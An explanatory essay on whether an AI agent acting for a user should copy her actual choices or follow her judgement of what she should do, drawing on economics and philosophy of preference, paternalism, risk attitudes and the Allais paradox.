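# Should an AI agent acting for you do what you do, or what you think you should do?

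## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose as its user would?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision. It might buy a plane ticket, for example, where a chatbot would only list flights. Users leave some details of a task open, and the obvious rule is for the agent to fill them in as the user would. This rule works well enough for people who do what they think they should do, but many people save less than they think wise or go to bed later than they think sensible. An agent whose job is to defer to such a person has to choose between matching what she does and matching what she thinks she should do.

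Suppose a traveller usually reaches the airport 50 minutes before departure and misses 1 flight in 10. She says she should arrive 90 minutes before. Her AI agent books her taxi, and it has both her travel history and her opinion. If it copies her history, she will keep missing flights about as often as before. If it follows her opinion, she will spend 40 more minutes at the airport on a typical trip, which she mostly chose not to do when she booked the taxi herself.

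In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether a successful proxy agent should behave as its user would behave, or as the user thinks, ahead of time, that they should behave. A proxy agent represents its user, unlike a tool, whose attitudes a developer sets to get good results. They leave the answer open, and remark that it might depend on the context and the agent's role.

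### Three kinds of preference

"Do what the user prefers" doesn't settle the matter, because the word "prefers" is ambiguous. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference.

Revealed preferences are the ones that best explain a person's actual behaviour. The traveller's revealed preference is therefore whatever ranking of waiting, rushing and missing flights would make 50 minutes the sensible choice, and more than one ranking would do so. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes this as a standing difficulty: a large set of goals would make any given stretch of behaviour optimal, so an observer has to assume something about how rational the person is before inferring what she wants.

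Stated preferences are the ones a person reports, either by answering test questions or by giving the agent an unprompted instruction. Clatterbuck and colleagues give them the slogan "do as I say, not as I do", which suits a user who thinks the agent could do better than she does.

Deep preferences are the ones that would best satisfy a person's fundamental values and commitments. The slogan for an agent that follows them is "do as I ought to, not as I say or do". The traveller might care most about not living in a hurry, even though she has never told anyone and does live in a hurry. An agent that served her deep preferences would help her slow down.

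Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that deep preferences might be the ideal target, but set them aside for two reasons. They are the hardest of the three to elicit. And if they depart from everything the user says and does, the agent can't learn them from the user's input, so a developer who wants to honour them must impose constraints from outside. The second reason is a little hasty, because what a person says she should do, after some thought, is surely at least weak evidence about her deeper values. But it does explain why a discussion of deference can give deep preferences little attention, because an agent that overrules both a user's words and her conduct for the sake of her true values has more or less stopped deferring to her.

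Economists have a concept similar to the deep preference. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a preference that everyone should respect. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may be revealing confusion about how risky those shares are. The traveller's 90 minutes is her opinion about what she should do, not a normative preference, and she could be wrong. If the queues at her airport are short, 70 minutes might serve her better than either number.

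### Four things that people call a stated preference

The middle category is too broad. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, divides preferences into only two kinds, explicit ones that the user specifies directly and implicit ones that the system infers from behaviour or context. Everything a user says about herself counts as explicit. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses "stated preference" for a written prompt that tells an agent how to choose, while other researchers use it for answers about imaginary choices. These are different kinds of statement, and the traveller could say all of the following in one evening without contradicting herself.

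| What the traveller says | What kind of statement it is | Arrival before departure |
|---|---|---|
| "Tomorrow I'll be there an hour before." | A forecast of what she will do | 60 minutes |
| "I like to go straight from security to my seat." | A report of what she likes | 40 minutes |
| "I should be there an hour and a half before." | A judgement of what she should do | 90 minutes |
| "Get me there two hours before." | An instruction to the agent | 120 minutes |

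None of the four matches the 50 minutes that she actually leaves herself.

Her forecast is off because she counts on keeping her resolutions, which is a common mistake. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* draws on meta-analyses showing that roughly half of the people who intend to take up a health-related behaviour, such as exercising more or going to a cancer screening, fail to follow through, and that intentions account for only about 30% of the variance in behaviour change. Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. In lottery experiments reviewed by Clatterbuck and colleagues, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people chose more cautiously when gambling for real money than in imaginary gambles, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Because the traveller is less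 careful than she expects to be, while Holt and Laury's subjects were more careful than their imaginary choices suggested, an agent can't just apply a standard correction to its user's predictions.

Even if her report of what she likes is accurate, it covers only how the trip feels and leaves out everything else she cares about. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked survey respondents to rank pairs of options twice, once by which they would choose and once by which would make them happier. One pair offered a job paying $80,000 a year, with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000 with unusual working hours. The two rankings usually agreed, but they differed systematically in some cases. Factors such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain the choices that predicted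 happiness did not. A person can know what she would enjoy and still neither choose it nor think she should.

The instruction is also odd because it overstates how much time the traveller thinks she needs. She asks for two hours because she knows she keeps taxis waiting, much as some people set their watches fast. If an agent takes the 120 minutes as her considered opinion and also gets her out of the door on time, she will sit at the gate for half an hour longer than even she thinks necessary. Instructions can also leave out things that matter to the user. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may find one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if she had thought to mention it, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

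That leaves the 90 minutes, which is her considered judgement. Psychologists also distinguish this kind of judgement from the forecast. *Pressing Obligations or Inspiring Potentials?* contrasts a person's "expected self" with her "ought self", on the hypothesis that people who have their expected self in mind predict their own performance more accurately.

Philosophers' and engineers' lists of what an AI system could align with tend to leave out the user's considered judgement. Gabriel separates six candidates: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what a person would want if she were rational and informed), interests and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the same six under the question "alignment with what?". None of them is quite "what this person, as she is now, thinks she should do". Informed preferences come closest, but the traveller's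 opinion about airports need not be well informed.

The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise their question about would and should directly after reviewing experiments like Holt and Laury's, in which people said what they *would* choose. Those experiments are good evidence that people's forecasts of their own choices are unreliable, but they have little bearing on whether an agent should act on a person's judgement, since someone can predict her own behaviour badly and still judge well what it should be.

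### Risk attitudes and expected utility

Choosing when to leave for the airport is a bet. A later taxi is certain to save time but raises the chance of missing the flight. A person's choice depends on how much she values each outcome, how likely she thinks each one is, and her risk attitude, which is how much weight she gives to possible losses and gains when the outcome is uncertain.

The standard theory has no separate place for the risk attitude. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and scores an action by the average of those utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

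$$EU = \sum_i p_i u_i$$

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a bet on a fair coin that wins 10 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. Someone who goes strictly by expected utility would choose the bet over a guaranteed 3 units, but a risk-averse person might well take the 3. The risk-averse person would also see a large difference between this bet and one that wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails, although both have an expected utility of 4.5.

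One way to put her caution into the arithmetic comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Start from the worst outcome, which the bettor is sure to get at least, and add the possible improvement, but shrink its probability first. If squaring the probability is the right amount of shrinkage for this person, the coin bet is worth −1 + 0.5² × 11 = 1.75 to her, and the certain 3 wins easily. (An older approach folds the caution into the utilities themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep the two apart, partly so that they can say what two people have in common when they value the same things and still act differently.)

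In their airport example, Pat and Matt hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early, and under this model the whole difference is due to their attitudes to risk. Most people are risk averse, like Pat, at least in the laboratory. In Holt and Laury's studies, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and only 6% to 15% were risk seeking.

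The traveller may be a bit like Pat and Matt in one person, since she books taxis as if she tolerates risk but gives her opinion as if she doesn't. Or she may have a single, steady attitude to risk and be mistaken about how long the security queue takes.

### Why behaviour and judgement part

When what a person does differs from what she says, the cause matters because it affects which of the two to distrust. Error and temptation are reasons to distrust what she does, while a mistaken view of her own behaviour or a wish to look good is a reason to distrust what she says.

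Error includes bad information, bad reasoning and inattention. The traveller may leave late because she remembers the roads as emptier than they are. Or she may accept the departure time her taxi app proposes without choosing one herself. This kind of passivity can have large effects. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after they were hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. The difference is unlikely to reflect different attitudes to old age.

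A person can give in to temptation without being mistaken about the facts. Economists model this as present bias, in which a person gives full weight to what happens now and reduced weight to everything later. Beshears and colleagues work through a case in which an effort is worth −4, its benefit one period later is worth +6, and everything that isn't immediate counts for half. For the traveller, the effort could be getting up 40 minutes earlier, and the benefit a calm trip and a surer seat. The evening before, both are in the future, so the plan is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1 and she intends to get up. When the alarm rings, the effort is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so the plan is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and she stays in bed. Beshears and colleagues point out that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, one for choices she makes in advance and one for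 choices she makes on the spot. So even "copy what she does" is ambiguous, because her record might show 90 minutes if she had to commit to a taxi the night before.

People also misjudge their own habits, because they remember surprising and unpleasant episodes more readily and deceive themselves in flattering ways. Suppose the traveller believes that she usually arrives 70 minutes early but actually arrives 50 minutes early. When she says she should arrive 90 minutes early, she may just mean "about 20 minutes earlier than I do now", in which case she wants to arrive 70 minutes early.

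Finally, people sometimes state an ideal only to make a good impression. The traveller may say 90 minutes because it sounds responsible. According to a review that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, this tendency to give socially desirable answers is the most studied form of response bias in the social sciences. They think it unclear whether people do the same with a machine, since users may feel less need to impress one. If the traveller does, her answer isn't her judgement of how early to arrive, and an agent that acts on it will keep her waiting at the gate.

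## What is the case for copying what the user does?

Economists and philosophers have defended respecting people's actual choices on several grounds, and their arguments mostly apply to an agent, even when copying the user looks like poor service. An agent that copied the traveller would get her to the airport 50 minutes before departure, even though she says it should be 90, and she would go on missing 1 flight in 10.

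### Choices cost something

The traveller gives up nothing by saying "90 minutes", but she has to give up 40 minutes of sleep to arrive that early. An observer can therefore learn more about how she weighs sleep against missed flights from her actions than from her words. Similarly, raising the stakes made Holt and Laury's gamblers more cautious only when they were playing for real money.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer demand on choices alone. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction they brought, which nobody could observe. Samuelson assumed only that choices are consistent, so that if a person picks x when she could have y, she never picks y when she could have x. This condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If her choices meet it across enough different sets of options, an economist can write down a single ranking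 that fits all of them. Bernheim traces a bolder view to the same period, that choice itself defines welfare, with no appeal to well-being or to goals behind the choice. On that view, the traveller's 50 minutes can't count as a mistake as long as her choices are consistent.

The case for copying doesn't need the bolder view, only the claim that choices are the best evidence available. In support of this claim, Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that when an investing agent learns from its user's record in a trading app, it learns from the same kind of act it will later perform for her.

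The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives his definition: Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. A preference in this sense is a kind of judgement, and it can rest on false beliefs. An observer who sees only Jill's choice can't tell how much of it is due to her beliefs.

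Suppose the traveller misses 1 flight in 10 and would miss none if she arrived 40 minutes earlier. If we ignore her attitude to risk, the earlier taxi is worth taking if a missed flight is worse for her than 400 minutes of waiting (40 ÷ 0.1). If she knows her record and still leaves late, a missed flight apparently bothers her less than that. But if she believes she misses only 1 flight in 50, her choice shows only that a missed flight bothers her less than 2,000 minutes of waiting (40 ÷ 0.02). It could bother her as much as 1,000 minutes of waiting, in which case leaving late is a mistake by her own standards, and an agent that copies her will make the same mistake.

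Hausman's point does less for the traveller's opinion than it might seem to, because her 90 minutes depends on her beliefs about roads and queues just as much as her 50 does. And when someone makes the same choice often, experience gives her a chance to correct her beliefs. The traveller has missed enough flights to have some idea of the odds. (Someone who chooses a pension plan may do so once, and find out how it went when it is too late to choose again.)

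Economists can also measure some beliefs through choices. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer what a person believes from the bets he accepts. For example, a researcher could offer the traveller a choice between $100 if tomorrow's security queue lasts more than half an hour and $100 if a die lands on six. If she picks the die, she thinks the chance of a long queue is less than one in six. When a person's beliefs don't match the actual frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin work out what he would have chosen if they had. An agent that did the same would no longer copy its user's behaviour, but it would still infer her priorities from her behaviour rather than her opinions. The argument from cost probably can't support more than this, because choices are good evidence of how much people mind things but poor evidence that they have their facts right.

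### Is it paternalist to override behaviour?

Even if the agent knows more about the queues than the traveller does, it may not be entitled to override her. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross on a "widespread view" among welfare economists that "welfare should be assessed on the basis of behaviorally derived utility functions". To judge whether an investment suits a cautious person, an economist who holds this view uses the degree of caution her choices display, without correcting it to the neutrality that expected utility theory demands. According to Harrison and Ross, economists hold this view mainly because they are concerned about paternalism. But in another article, *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017), Harrison and Ross draw on a consulting project for an investment bank and conclude that economists have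 to judge case by case which forms of paternalism are appropriate.

Clatterbuck and colleagues follow the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in defining paternalism as interfering with someone's ability to set and pursue their own goals, without their consent, because you believe it will benefit them. An agent that books the 90-minute taxi because its developer thinks people should be punctual seems paternalistic by this definition.

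The definition fits less clearly when an agent books the same taxi because the traveller herself thinks she should arrive 90 minutes early. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have defended a similar idea for public policy. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends steering people with defaults, reminders and warnings that leave them free to choose otherwise, to make them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein later defended that phrase in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017), where he accepts that such steering is still paternalism, but a mild kind that concerns means and not ends. He compares it to using a GPS device, where the driver sets the destination and the device is supposed to find a better route than she would.

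The economist Robert Sugden thinks that this stretches the word "paternalism" too far. In his reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) says the term "loses any useful meaning" if it covers every expert whom people hire voluntarily, including car mechanics and gardeners. Neither side objects to the GPS device itself. Their disagreement matters for an AI agent because the traveller has hired the agent too, and it is unclear what she hired it to do. If she told it to get her to the airport when she ought to be there, she has consented, and the charge of paternalism fails. But she may only have remarked, while planning another trip, that she should leave earlier. If the agent then books an early taxi without asking, it acts on her opinion without her consent. People hold many opinions about what they should do, such as eating less cake, that they don't want anyone to enforce.

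So the user's own judgement weakens the charge of paternalism, but only her consent removes it. It is unclear how many people would consent, and Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about this. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, such as eating too much or saving too little, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that it is very easy to say yes to a question about any issue, large or small, in any part of life, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would prefer to count the people who take up a restraint when offered one. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which added a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their own accounts for a fixed period. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, which is roughly 0.1% of users a week and less than 6% over a year, even if nobody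 pressed the button twice.

The two figures aren't really comparable, since many of the firm's users may gamble without any trouble and a lockout is drastic. But the button shows how a copying agent could respect a user's wish for restraint. Users give something up when they press it, so pressing it counts as behaviour. A traveller who pays extra for a taxi that she can't postpone has shown that she prefers to leave early, and the agent can act on that preference without overriding anything she does.

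An agent that thinks its user is making a mistake can also tell her so. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations, from "shaping", which exploits flaws in how they decide. The agent could book the usual taxi and mention that the traveller has missed three of her last thirty flights. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that someone must sometimes interfere in an emergency, when there is no time to get consent, but booking an airport taxi is rarely an emergency.

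### The lucky bet

Sunstein defends interfering only with how a person pursues what she wants. His defence extends to interfering with her attitude to risk only if her caution is a means to what she wants, rather than part of what she wants.

Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a financial adviser whose client is fairly cautious and values money. She discovers that he made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings, which could have cost her everything. The bet paid off, leaving her with slightly more than safer investments would have. They ask whether he has deprived her of anything she values.

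On the instrumental view, he hasn't, because a risk attitude is a strategy for getting other things, and the client got more of what her strategy was for. Lara Buchak describes risk attitudes this way, saying that a cautious person thinks guaranteeing herself something moderately good is a better way to get some of what she wants than making something very good merely possible. If that's all there is to caution, an agent with a different strategy might serve the client just as well, or better if her caution comes from bad reasoning.

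On the intrinsic view, the client has lost something even though she made a profit, because she didn't want anyone to take risks with her money. This view supports deference, because an agent that adopts its user's risk attitude gives her something she values each time it makes a decision, whatever the outcome.

As it stands, the adviser in the story looks bad mainly because staking everything for a slightly better return is a bad bet for almost anyone, cautious or not. The story separates the two views only if a risk-neutral person would accept the bet. Suppose the safe plan yields $420,000, while the bet yields $430,000 with a probability of 98% and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth $421,400 on average, so a risk-neutral person would take it. If the client squares the probability of the improvement, like the cautious bettor in Buchak's model, she values the bet at 0.98² × $430,000, or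 about $413,000, and refuses it. The adviser makes the bet anyway and wins, leaving her $10,000 better off than under the safe plan. On the instrumental view nothing counts against that gain, but on the intrinsic view her exposure to a risk she didn't want to run does.

The adviser's secrecy poses a problem for the intrinsic view. One reason to mind risk is the distress it causes, and the client felt none while the bet was open because she didn't know about it. If she minds only the distress, the bet didn't harm her until she found out. But Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a risk attitude can also be central to a person's idea of herself as an agent, so that acting against it is alienating even when the results are good. This kind of value doesn't depend on what she knows, just as someone who wants a faithful husband wants him to be faithful even if she would never discover an affair.

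Accepting the instrumental view doesn't excuse the adviser either. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish whether the client lost something she values from whether the adviser wronged her, and he made the bet without her informed consent. He also couldn't have known it would pay off. If he made the same bet separately for a hundred clients, he should expect to ruin about two of them.

This argument supports using the user's risk attitude instead of the agent's or the developer's. It does much less to show that the agent should infer that attitude from her behaviour instead of her judgement, and the traveller's behaviour and judgement conflict. If how risk feels is what matters, her behaviour is probably the better guide, because a person who dreads rushing through the terminal has a reason to stop leaving herself so little time. What she says she should do is more likely to be the better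 guide if her idea of herself is what matters. In that case, a copying agent would be in much the same position as the adviser, because it would take risks for her that she doesn't want to be the sort of person to take.

### Is there a rational self to appeal to?

Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no such thing as what a user would choose if she were thinking clearly. People who want an agent to override her behaviour often say that it would serve this hypothetical choice. Infante and colleagues criticise "preference purification", a method that many behavioural economists use when a person's choices are inconsistent. The economist treats some of the choices as mistakes, tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and counts her as better off when she gets that.

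Often, though, nobody can say which choice was the mistake. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who were given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when deciding whether to sell it back. The median was only $3.12 among students who could choose between a mug and money. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't mean the healthier choice was right.

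Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks cream cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should show what Joe really prefers.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But to decide which is better for him overall, he also needs a way to weigh health against enjoyment, and reasoning alone may not supply one. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it, so his choice may depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's does. If a fully rational being had to rank every pair of options,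 SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and there would be little reason to call that ranking Joe's.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification depends on seeing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology doesn't support the existence of this inner agent. They don't claim that people never make mistakes. Some households fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for the same energy. They would presumably rather pay less, so an agent that copied their choice would serve them badly.

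Infante and colleagues also consider a case that resembles the position of an AI agent. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about imaginary treatments. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose fitting a model to the answers, removing the parts that represent distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, and then choosing by expected utility. Infante and colleagues can't see what error this corrects. People depart from expected utility even when the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, so the cause is hardly misinformation about the probabilities. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, also finds this kind of correction problematic, even for someone who accepts both expected utility theory and paternalism about means. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor use the calculation to reconcile the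 conflicting answers, as long as nobody claims that the result shows what the patient really wants.

Sugden's "opportunity criterion" values people's freedom to choose from a wide range of options, whether or not their preferences are consistent. He prefers this to basing welfare on preferences. The criterion rests on a contractarian approach, in which recommendations are meant for citizens looking for terms they can all accept, rather than for a benevolent planner. Sugden argues that opportunity comes before welfare on this approach. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want public officials, as their agents, to respect those choices. A user might likewise want her AI agent to respect her choices.

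This is a good argument against an agent that claims to serve its user's hidden rational self, but a weaker one for copying what the user does. Joe's behaviour depends on the layout of the counter, and when an agent orders his lunch there is no counter, so the agent would have to decide which version of Joe to copy. Sugden's view seems to favour showing Joe the menu, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

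The argument also doesn't rule out following the user's considered judgement. The traveller actually said 90 minutes, so it isn't the imaginary choice of an imaginary reasoner. Sugden agrees that when people acknowledge a self-control problem and a nudge helps them with it, they are better off by their own judgement. He only doubts that such cases are common. But judgements can depend on context as much as choices do. The traveller might say 120 minutes on the day she misses a flight and 60 after a dull morning at the gate.

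Sunstein replies that most cases are easier than Joe's lunch. He imagines Edna, a professor who thinks that joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. The university starts to enrol staff automatically, and she is glad. We can see that this serves her without postulating an inner Edna. He concedes that other cases are harder, such as that of Thomas, who is unsure about an operation and will be content with whichever option his doctor recommends. Sunstein thinks that the test of people's own judgement leaves more than one acceptable answer here, and that the doctor must ask directly what would be good for Thomas. Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment proves much, because Thomas might read a website that frames the risks the other way just before the operation and wish he had chosen differently. An agent that treats its user's satisfaction as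 proof that it chose well faces the same difficulty.

Other replies avoid assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification with a standard of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely more directly on behaviour. They count x as better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, and they show that no criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling choice. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that their framework survives Sugden's critique. If so, there is less reason to adopt his more radical proposal.

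However, the criterion doesn't settle the traveller's choice. Suppose she picks 90 minutes when she books the night before and 50 when she books in the morning, and never picks three hours. The agent can rule out three hours, but it can't rank 50 against 90, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices that a person made when she was unable to pay attention, process information or carry out her plans. If that describes her in the mornings, the agent can discard those choices and rank 90 above 50. But one could also discard the evening choices, on the ground that she can't imagine at ten at night how tired she will be at six, and then 50 ranks above 90. Her choices alone don't show which of them to discard.

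## What is the case for following what the user thinks they should do?

The traveller's choices don't show which ones an agent should discard, but she may have an opinion about that. People often decide later that a choice was a mistake, and an agent that only copies their choices will keep making it. The best-known case involves two pairs of bets that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

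### The Allais choices

Allais offers two choices between bets, which are settled by drawing one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The first choice is between Bet A, which pays $1 million for certain, and Bet B, which has a 10% chance of paying $5 million, an 89% chance of paying $1 million and a 1% chance of paying nothing. The second is between Bet C, which has an 11% chance of paying $1 million and otherwise pays nothing, and Bet D, which has a 10% chance of paying $5 million and otherwise pays nothing.

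| | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bet B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Bet C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Bet D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, most people prefer A to B and D to C. Experience with risk doesn't seem to eliminate this pattern. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) found some of it among both students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade.

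Either preference is easy to understand alone, but someone who goes by expected utility can't have both. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring D to C means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

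and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This contradicts the result for the first pair, whatever numbers we put in for the three utilities.

In *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber describes the second pair of bets as the first pair with a shared 89% chance of $1 million removed. In the table, C is the same as A and D is the same as B on balls 1 to 11. On the other 89 balls, the two bets in each pair pay the same, so those balls give no reason to prefer either one. This reasoning relies on the principle that whatever two bets have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them, which economists call independence.

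An agent that copies a typical user takes the safe bet in the first pair and the risky bet in the second. Copying is a good way to predict her, but the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes in its section on prospect theory that a theory that better matches human choices isn't necessarily the best one for an artificial agent to act on.

A user who accepts independence and is embarrassed to have broken it can repair her choices by switching from D to C, which makes her cautious in both pairs, or from A to B, which makes her bold in both. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the principle, was offered similar bets with somewhat smaller prizes and at first made the same inconsistent choices as most people. He then laid the bets out in a table by ticket number, asked himself what he wanted on the first eleven tickets alone, and switched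 to the cautious bet in the second pair. "I have corrected an error", he wrote. Another person could look at the same table and decide that the error was turning down Bet B.

So her judgement that the two choices should agree may not be enough to tell an agent which bet to take. The choice matters a lot, because the bold bet is worth $390,000 more on average in each pair. To follow her judgement, the agent needs to know more about it, such as whether she would take a certain $1 million over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

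The user may also reject independence. Buchak's way of valuing bets allows the Allais pattern, because a cautious person shrinks the probability of each improvement over the worst outcome. Suppose that winning nothing is worth 0 to the user, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, and that she squares the probability of each improvement. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she takes A. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the same attitude to risk leads her to take D.

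Regret can give her another reason. If she picks B and wins nothing, she knows that A would have made her a millionaire. But if she picks D and wins nothing, the chance that C would have paid is only 1 in 90, as long as nobody tells her which ball came up. A person who minds that kind of regret could accept every step of the derivation above and still keep her choices, so the agent can't tell from the pattern alone whether she has made a mistake by her own standards.

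### What people do when they can revise

Allais hinted that experiments could help define rationality. Mongin (2017) describes a short series of papers from the 1970s that took up this idea and found ways to elicit people's reasons for their choices.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais bets. Those who broke independence then read an argument for respecting it, and the others read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking independence was still the most common pattern. The group was small and the bets were imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent experiments of the same kind, run to modern standards, support the result.

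In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a different answer by asking people about principles before asking about bets. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six principles of consistent choice, written as rules about coloured circles that stood for unspecified bets. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a paid choice for them or make the choice themselves. About 85% wanted the rule to choose. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10% wanted these opposite rules to choose for them.

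The participants then made 33 choices between bets, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had asked for a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. So an agent that watches someone choose may learn very little about which principles she accepts.

In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had asked for next to the choices that broke it. They could change their bets, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, covering only independence and its opposite.

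| Rule broken | Violations | Changed the bets | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the bets and the rule.)

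The first row is good evidence for following a person's judgement. When people resolved a conflict between a bet and a rule, they usually decided the bet was wrong. For transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, they changed the bets in 66% of cases and dropped the rule in 5%.

The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule that matters most for the Allais choices. Online participants who had asked for the opposite of independence changed their bets to fit that nonsensical rule just as often as others changed theirs to fit independence, so some of the revising must have come from confusion or a habit of going along with rules. Participants who did worse on puzzles that reward checking one's first answer were about twice as likely to change their bets (36%) as to drop independence (17%). Those who did better were about equally likely to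 do either (27% and 30%). If careful thinkers were less attached to independence, that would weaken the case for it, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret.

The laboratory sessions also included a narrower rule, branch independence. Under this rule, if two bets share an outcome, replacing it with another in both bets shouldn't change which one a person chooses. The Allais pattern breaks this rule directly. When participants' choices broke it, they changed their bets 55% of the time and never simply dropped the rule, but there were only 22 such cases.

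In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used choices closer to ones an agent might make. They asked 596 Cornell students to pick between imaginary retirement investments that would give them different amounts of money to spend each year from age 65. Some questions described the same investment in two ways, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. Students whose answers didn't match saw both questions on one screen, said whether it made sense to choose differently, and could change either answer, both or neither. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the process.

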